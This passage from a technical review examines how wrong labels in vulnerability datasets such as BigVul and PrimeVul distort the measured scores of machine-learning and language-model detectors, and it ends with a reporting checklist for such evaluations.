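Training starts with the easiest 10% of the functions. The difficulty limit then rises, adding at most another 10% of the data in each pass. It rises faster when few functions are in use and when their difficulties are similar. Functions with wrong labels tend to look difficult, so they enter training late, after the model has learned the main patterns. They still enter eventually unless training stops first.

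SPLVD reached an F1 of 0.892 on BigVul, 0.687 on Devign and 0.435 on ReVeal, a dataset from two open-source projects. The next-best detectors scored 0.863, 0.670 and 0.421. Removing the self-paced part lowered F1 by 2.4%, 3.6% and 2.0%. The 74.8% accuracy that Cheng and colleagues report for Devign can't be right, because their precision and recall imply about 63%.

### Errors with a pattern

Random label errors do little harm to pretrained models. In Wang and colleagues' Java experiment, CodeBERT's accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.1% when half of the training labels were wrong at random. It fell to 85.6% when 40% of the labels were wrong but all the mislabeled examples in a class had the same wrong label.

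Errors in vulnerability data are closer to the second kind. One tangled commit can mislabel several functions at once, as in the zstd case, where three of four labels were wrong. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions, and most of its reports led to the wrong code changes. If 90% of the labels from a project with that share were wrong, compared with 40% elsewhere, the overall error rate would be 58%, which does not match the rate in either group. A model can also learn to associate the project's coding style with the label "vulnerable". It will then predict the wrong labels confidently, so confident learning will keep them.

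Out-of-sample predictions do not prevent this if functions from the same project are in every part of the data. Splitting by commit or project helps, because the model then judges each group without having seen that group's errors. Another safeguard is to train the judging model on better labels. *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2024) used models trained on human-labelled files to find errors among the labels that D2A's analyser had produced.

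Errors in the safe class also follow patterns. In Firefox, Croft, Babar and Chen found that buffer overflows stayed latent for 209 days on average, compared with 26 days for improper input validation. Hidden flaws were also unusually common in the folders for media and inter-process communication. These patterns contradict Wen and colleagues' assumption that $c$ is constant. The best Firefox method did not correct for either pattern.

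Positive-unlabelled learning also assumes that every vulnerable label is right. Risse and colleagues accepted only 39% of these labels in BigVul, and the method would never correct the wrong ones. It suits a dataset like PrimeVul much better, since PrimeVul's vulnerable labels are mostly correct and its untouched functions remain unchecked.

Confident learning can mistake overlap between weakness types for label error. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles were labeled with the parent class, "projectile". CWE-119 is likewise the parent of CWE-787, so pruning would remove defensible labels. Nong and colleagues found that NVD labels are most reliable for the weakness family and least reliable for the exact sub-type. A large count of apparent label errors between two related CWEs is therefore a reason to merge the classes or allow both labels.

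### When a better score means little

Most of these studies measure their gains on test sets that contain the same kinds of error as the training data. If the test errors were random, this would mainly hide progress. For a detector with true accuracy $a$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong test labels in each class, unrelated to its mistakes, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

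With 20% of the labels wrong, an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75% would be measured as one from 62% to 65%, so the better detector would still score higher.

When label errors follow a pattern, a worse detector can score higher than a better one. According to VulValidate's results, at most 56.6% of BigVul's vulnerable labels are correct. A perfect detector would classify the rest as not vulnerable, so against BigVul's labels its recall would be at most 0.566 and its F1 at most 0.72. SPLVD's F1 was 0.892. Cheng and colleagues say they cleaned the data first, but they still count 10,900 vulnerable functions, as many as in the uncleaned copy. Unless their test set was far more accurate than BigVul as a whole, part of SPLVD's score must come from reproducing wrong labels.

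A gain of two or three points on such a test set therefore can't show that a method handles label noise better. A detector that had stopped learning the label errors might even score lower. The test labels need a separate check, by people or by running the code, and the method under test should not be used to choose which labels to correct.

### Choosing labels to review

Wang and colleagues suggest using these methods to help experts build better datasets instead of making models robust. The model then only ranks suspicious labels, and a reviewer decides whether `read_comment` has a wrong label or a subtle flaw. Testing the 1,000 most suspicious labels with VulValidate would cost around USD 1,700.

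No ranking method is clearly best. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared many of them on image and tabular data. The most consistent method averaged the model's probabilities over all training passes, then subtracted the given label's probability from that of the most likely other class. Nobody has repeated this comparison on vulnerability data.

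Reviewers should also check a random sample of labels without knowing which ones the model flagged. If the error rate is as high in the random sample as among the flagged labels, the ranking is not helping to find errors. This could easily happen on Devign, where only 11.5% of the labels PILOT disputed turned out to be wrong, while manual audits rejected at least 20% of randomly sampled vulnerable labels.

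## Scoring detectors against corrected labels

Wrong labels in a test set change a detector's score even when the detector stays the same. Suppose 100 test functions are labelled vulnerable and 43 of those labels are wrong. A detector flags 45 of the 57 truly vulnerable functions, 35 of the 43 mislabelled ones and 10 functions labelled safe.

| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
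| True positives | 80 | 45 |
| False positives | 10 | 45 |
| False negatives | 20 | 12 |
| Precision | 80/90 = 89% | 45/90 = 50% |
| Recall | 80/100 = 80% | 45/57 = 79% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Correcting the labels turns 35 true positives into false positives, so precision drops by almost half. Recall hardly changes, because the detector flagged 81% of the mislabelled functions and 79% of the truly vulnerable ones.

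More generally, let $e$ be the share of vulnerable labels that are wrong, $a$ the share of truly vulnerable functions that the detector flags, and $b$ the share of mislabelled ones that it flags. The share of its true positives that survive the correction is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,a}{(1-e)\,a + e\,b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, this is $1-e$, so precision falls in proportion to the label errors.

Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. A second detector that flags the same 45 vulnerable functions and the same 10 safe ones, but none of the mislabelled ones, is clearly better. Its F1 is lower than the first detector's on the original labels (0.58 against 0.84) but higher on the corrected labels (0.80 against 0.61).

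Croft and colleagues measured how much precision fell when they corrected the labels of 70 functions per dataset that they had audited by hand. All of these functions had been labelled vulnerable, so precision started at 100%. With corrected labels it fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A, while recall did not change significantly. Each loss is a little larger than the share of wrong labels in the sample (20%, 46% and 71%). The detectors therefore seem to have been at least as likely to flag a mislabelled function as a vulnerable one, although the Devign sample had only 14 wrong labels.

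### Re-scoring and retraining five detectors

Zhang and Chen repeated this comparison on much larger test sets, using the labels they had corrected by running the code. They tested two detectors built on pretrained language models (CodeT5 and LineVul) and three that represent code as a graph (DeepDFA, Devign and ReVeal). They scored each trained model against the original labels and then against the corrected ones. They then trained a new model on the corrected labels.

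LineVul's precision on BigVul fell from 0.907 to 0.467 when only the test labels and the selection of test functions changed. Its recall stayed at about 0.81, much as in the example above. The table gives F1 for all five detectors. The last two columns leave out the functions that the audit relabelled from vulnerable to safe.

| Dataset | Detector | Original labels | Re-scored | Retrained | Re-scored, without relabelled functions | Retrained, without relabelled functions |
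|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.884 | 0.610 | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.782 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.855 | 0.594 | 0.665 | 0.785 | 0.715 |
| BigVul | DeepDFA | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.714 |
| BigVul | Devign | 0.270 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.240 |
| BigVul | ReVeal | 0.334 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 0.324 | 0.239 | 0.223 | 0.243 | 0.225 |
| DiverseVul | LineVul | 0.315 | 0.226 | 0.247 | 0.231 | 0.248 |
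| DiverseVul | DeepDFA | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.222 | 0.132 | 0.223 |
| DiverseVul | Devign | 0.247 | 0.186 | 0.206 | 0.187 | 0.207 |
| DiverseVul | ReVeal | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.196 |

Re-scoring against the corrected labels lowered every F1 score. On BigVul, the comparison is cleanest for CodeT5 and LineVul, because Zhang and Chen chose new decision thresholds for the three graph detectors. The drops reflect both the changed labels and the removal of undecided functions from the test sets. These functions make up a third of DiverseVul's vulnerable class.

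LineVul's AUC, which measures how well it ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones, fell only from 0.965 to 0.960. The relabelled functions join a very large safe class, so even ranking them badly barely changes the average. Reporting only AUC could therefore hide this kind of label error.

Retraining on corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. On BigVul, however, most of this gain came from the relabelled functions. Without them, only DeepDFA still improved, and the other four did worse than before retraining.

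According to the published precision and recall, relabelled functions caused about 72% of LineVul's false alarms on the corrected test set before retraining. Retraining removed roughly four fifths of those false alarms, but recall fell from 82% to 66%. If the corrections are right, fewer false alarms on harmless functions is a benefit, but LineVul did not get better at separating confirmed flaws from the rest of the safe code.

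On DiverseVul, four detectors keep their advantage without the relabelled functions. DeepDFA gains the most, from 0.132 to 0.223, while the others gain only one or two points. Zhang and Chen report a single training run for each result, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The detectors were also trained on a corrected merger of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. CodeT5 did best, with an F1 of 0.42. It found 40% of the vulnerable functions, and 45% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

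### The fall from BigVul to PrimeVul

In 2024, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, on BigVul. It reached an F1 of 0.683 on BigVul's own test set but only 0.031 on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 on PrimeVul's test set to 0.181.

The two tests differ in more than label quality. PrimeVul also splits its data by date and has no exact copies of vulnerable functions across the split, while 12.7% of BigVul's test samples had a copy in training. Vulnerable functions make up 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, compared with about 5.8% of BigVul's.

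Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which by itself lowers F1. If StarCoder2's precision and recall on BigVul were both 68%, it would raise a false alarm on about 2% of the safe functions. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on PrimeVul's mix of vulnerable and safe functions, F1 would drop from 0.68 to about 0.57. The rest of the fall must come from some combination of labels, duplicates, later commits and different code, whose effects cannot be separated in this experiment.

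Ding and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance harmed training. They increased the penalty for errors on vulnerable functions by up to 40 times when training UniXcoder, a smaller code model. F1 rose from 0.21 to at most about 0.24, but the model still missed around 90% of the vulnerable functions at a strict false-alarm limit.

"Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models: How Far Are We?" proposes the Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, missed 89.6%. It therefore found about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions in the test set, while wrongly flagging up to 126 of the 25,216 safe ones. A detector can have a reasonable F1 and still miss most vulnerable functions at this limit. CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.63 on BigVul but missed 82%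 of them.

### Paired evaluation

In a paired evaluation, the detector gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version of a function and clears the repaired one. Ding and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged |

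StarCoder2 classified both versions of the function correctly in 2.3% of PrimeVul's pairs and labeled both as safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, classified both correctly in 12.9% and labeled both as vulnerable in 54.3%. Random guessing got 22.7% of pairs right, so Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

Random guessing is a misleading baseline here, as Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, explain. A program that flags every function with probability $p$, without reading it, gets

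$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{reversed}) = p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$, random guessing gets 25% of pairs correct but also reverses 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, so that random guessing has a net score of zero for every value of $p$. GPT-4's net score was 4.6 points (73 correct pairs against 47 reversed), slightly better than chance.

The net score also helps when judging training methods. *MiST* (2026), which gives language models extra training on cybersecurity material, reports more correct pairs than the Qwen models it started from. This increase could come from better detection or from flagging closer to half of the functions. The number of reversed pairs would help distinguish between these explanations.

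### A test on whole codebases

Developers usually want to scan a whole program, not just the files near a known fix. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam et al., 2024) introduces Real-Vul, a dataset built from every function in the ten BigVul projects with the most vulnerabilities. Its test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so 0.12% are labelled vulnerable. The paper calls the others "uncertain" because nobody has shown that they are safe.

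When trained and tested on BigVul, LineVul had a precision of 96% and a recall of 84%. On Real-Vul, the same model had a precision of 1% and a recall of 90%, with 114,629 false alarms. Class balance explains a large part of the drop in precision. If LineVul had kept its BigVul false-alarm rate of roughly 0.2%, its precision on Real-Vul would still have fallen to about 32%. It actually flagged about 12.6% of the uncertain functions, so it also performed badly on the ordinary code that BigVul leaves out.

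The recall of 90% is probably too high. Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from BigVul, so LineVul had probably seen many of them in training.

After retraining on all of Real-Vul's training data, LineVul correctly flagged no vulnerable functions but was still 99% accurate. When trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions, it had 11% precision and 99% recall. The published AUC of 51% can't be right, since those two figures imply an AUC of at least 98%. Chakraborty and colleagues took the uncertain functions for training and testing from two snapshots of the same projects, so many of the same functions probably appeared in both sets.

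Real-Vul makes the class balance realistic but doesn't correct the vulnerable labels. Chromium supplies 57% of Real-Vul's vulnerable labels, and it is the source of many of BigVul's wrong labels.

### High scores from word counts

Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone. It scored an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul and 0.62 on Devign, where the best published detector scored 0.68. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

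Flagging every function in the tested copy of Devign would give an F1 of 0.65, which is higher than the word-count classifier's 0.62. Accuracy is more informative on this nearly balanced dataset. The classifier reached 63%, while calling every function safe would reach 52%. On BigVul, where vulnerable functions are rare, the classifier's F1 of 0.86 means that vocabulary alone predicts most of the labels. It may be recognising particular projects or kinds of commit.

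Correcting labels may not remove such shortcuts, so dataset builders should run a word-count classifier on the corrected data too and compare its score with the detector's.

### Which drops come from wrong labels

| Comparison | Change in score | What differs between the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| LineVul on BigVul, re-scored | Precision 0.91 to 0.47 | Labels, and the removal of undecided functions |
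| LineVul on D2A, without leaked copies | MCC 0.77 to 0.14 | Duplicates |
| StarCoder2, from BigVul to PrimeVul | F1 0.68 to 0.03 | Labels, duplicates, class balance, dates and projects |
| LineVul, from BigVul to Real-Vul | Precision 0.96 to 0.01 | Class balance and the kind of safe code |

Only the first comparison gives a good estimate of the effect of wrong labels. Attributing the whole fall in scores on PrimeVul or Real-Vul to wrong labels would be a mistake.

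### Current language models on paired data

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven large language models in 2026 on six paired benchmarks, including PrimeVul. Each model read one function at a time, without tools or the surrounding program, and answered three times. The majority answer counted. The share of correct pairs ranged from 6% to 25%. These are results for five of the models on the largest benchmark, a sample of 1,000 pairs:

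| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |

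GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.667. Across all models and benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs.

The small Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed far more. By net score, Opus is clearly ahead.

The best model got 18% of PrimeVul's pairs right, and wrong labels cannot explain a score that low. If the "vulnerable" function in a pair is actually safe, a perfect detector labels both versions safe and is marked wrong on that pair. According to VulValidate's results, 92–99% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels are correct, so these errors would lower a perfect detector's score by at most 8 percentage points. Some repaired versions may also still be vulnerable, which would lower the maximum score further,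 but hardly to 18%.

Half of the 1,000 pairs in the table come from flaws that someone reproduced by running the program. A crash confirms that the program had a flaw, but it does not by itself show that the paired function caused it. Even with this stronger evidence, no model got more than about a quarter of the pairs right.

Missing context is a more likely limit, since Risse and colleagues could not confirm any of their 151 real flaws from the function alone. The function's text still contains some useful signal. For each of six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifiers ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 81–82% of pairs, compared with 50–57% for the models' own answers. However, the classifiers relied on code that patches add, so they may have learned to recognize repairs without learning whether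 the old code was dangerous.

A detector's score also depends on the instructions and control code around the model. *MetaVul* (2026) searches automatically for better versions of both. It raised GPT-4o's paired accuracy on PrimeVul above that of earlier methods without changing GPT-4o itself. The search tried six designs, so the best one's score may be partly luck.

A method can also find more flaws by flagging more code. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), the earlier method GPTLens had a recall of 78% on PrimeVul but flagged 75% of the safe functions. On a balanced test set, this gives an F1 of 0.62. On PrimeVul's full test set, the same rates would give a precision of 2.8%, compared with 2.7% for flagging functions at random.

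### Agents with access to the repository

Some newer tests provide the missing context. *AEGIS* (2026), for example, uses the commit link for each PrimeVul pair to download the program as of that commit, then builds a graph of the surrounding code.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, access to whole repositories. Both ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test covered five weakness types and used 801 functions from PrimeVul, ReposVul and R2Vul, about half of them vulnerable.

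The agents missed most of the flaws that depend on when a program releases memory. On use-after-free, Codex had a precision of 93% and a recall of 32%. On double free, where a program releases the same memory twice, Claude Code had a precision of 92% and a recall of 21%. This corresponds to flagging 12 functions, 11 of them vulnerable, and missing 42 of the 53 vulnerable functions. If five of those 42 were wrongly labeled vulnerable, recall would rise only to 23%. Label errors at the rate found in PrimeVul therefore make little difference here.

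Zhao and colleagues' own system, LeanGuard, lists the dangerous operations in a function and checks whether the code protects each one. A language model can correct the list, but its claim that the code is safe is not enough to dismiss a danger. The check runs in Lean 4, a program for verifying formal proofs. With Claude Code, LeanGuard raised recall on double free from 21% to 41% and F1 from 0.34 to 0.54. Flagging everything in a balanced test gives a higher F1 of 0.67, so precision and recall are more useful than F1 for comparing these systems. LeanGuard is also given the weakness type to look for, which makes the task easier than an open search.

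### Newly discovered vulnerabilities

Low scores on these benchmarks do not mean that current AI systems are poor at finding vulnerabilities. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence from real software and found that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and patch flaws without human help. Open-weight models matched them at discovery and confirmation within months. Lbath and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly always without human help.

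These systems can read the rest of the program, run it, and report only the findings they can support, none of which a function-level benchmark allows. The benchmark results above also come from different models, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, argue that researchers should judge detectors by the new vulnerabilities they find, because public benchmarks may be in a model's training data and many of their labels are wrong. Korda and Evron work for Knostic, which develops the OpenAnt detector, so they have an interest in this kind of test. But their argument is sound for precision, because a maintainer's confirmation of a new flaw is much better evidence than an old dataset label.

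Such tests measure recall poorly. Lbath and colleagues measure correctness by the share of reported results that hold up, partly because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed. In OpenSSL, for example, OpenAnt narrows 15,232 functions to 390 that outside input can reach, and then to 49 that it considers exposed. Any flaw in the other functions goes unreported without lowering the score.

Label errors limit the measured score on BigVul, where published scores are already higher than a perfect detector could get. They don't yet limit scores on PrimeVul's pairs, but they will matter once detectors get around 90% of the pairs right. Searches for new vulnerabilities don't rely on dataset labels, and their main uncertainty is the number of missed flaws.

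A benchmark with known answers is still useful for estimating that number. One option is to give the agent a program as it stood just before a CVE was fixed and check whether the agent finds the flaw. The CVE should be newer than the model's training data, and the agent must not be able to look up the advisory or the fix.

### A reporting checklist

1. Name the exact copy of the dataset and give the number of vulnerable and safe test functions. PrimeVul's paper lists 564 test pairs, for example, while *AEGIS* uses 435.

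2. Report the error rate of the test labels, with its interval and the definition of a correct label. Cover the vulnerable, untouched and repaired functions separately.

3. Save the detector's predictions and score them against both the original and the corrected labels before retraining anything. Keep the threshold fixed. Count undecided functions once as vulnerable and once as safe to get a range.

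4. After retraining, compare the old and new models on the same test functions, with and without the relabelled ones. Train each model several times and report the spread.

5. Publish all four counts (true and false positives and negatives) along with precision, recall and MCC. Add the scores for flagging everything and for a classifier that uses only word counts.

6. Report the share of flaws missed at a fixed false-alarm rate, choosing the threshold on validation data. Then calculate how many false alarms this rate would mean for a whole codebase.

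7. For paired data, report all four outcomes and the net score with its interval. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's rankings, only 3 of the 36 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically clear.

8. State how the data was split and how many test functions have a near-duplicate in training.

9. For language models, give the model version, prompt, tools, available context and number of attempts. Also report the output limit and how many answers lacked a verdict. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its answers.

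10. For new vulnerabilities, report how many findings the system submitted, how many the maintainers confirmed or rejected, and how much people helped. Add its recall on recently disclosed flaws that it could not have seen in training.
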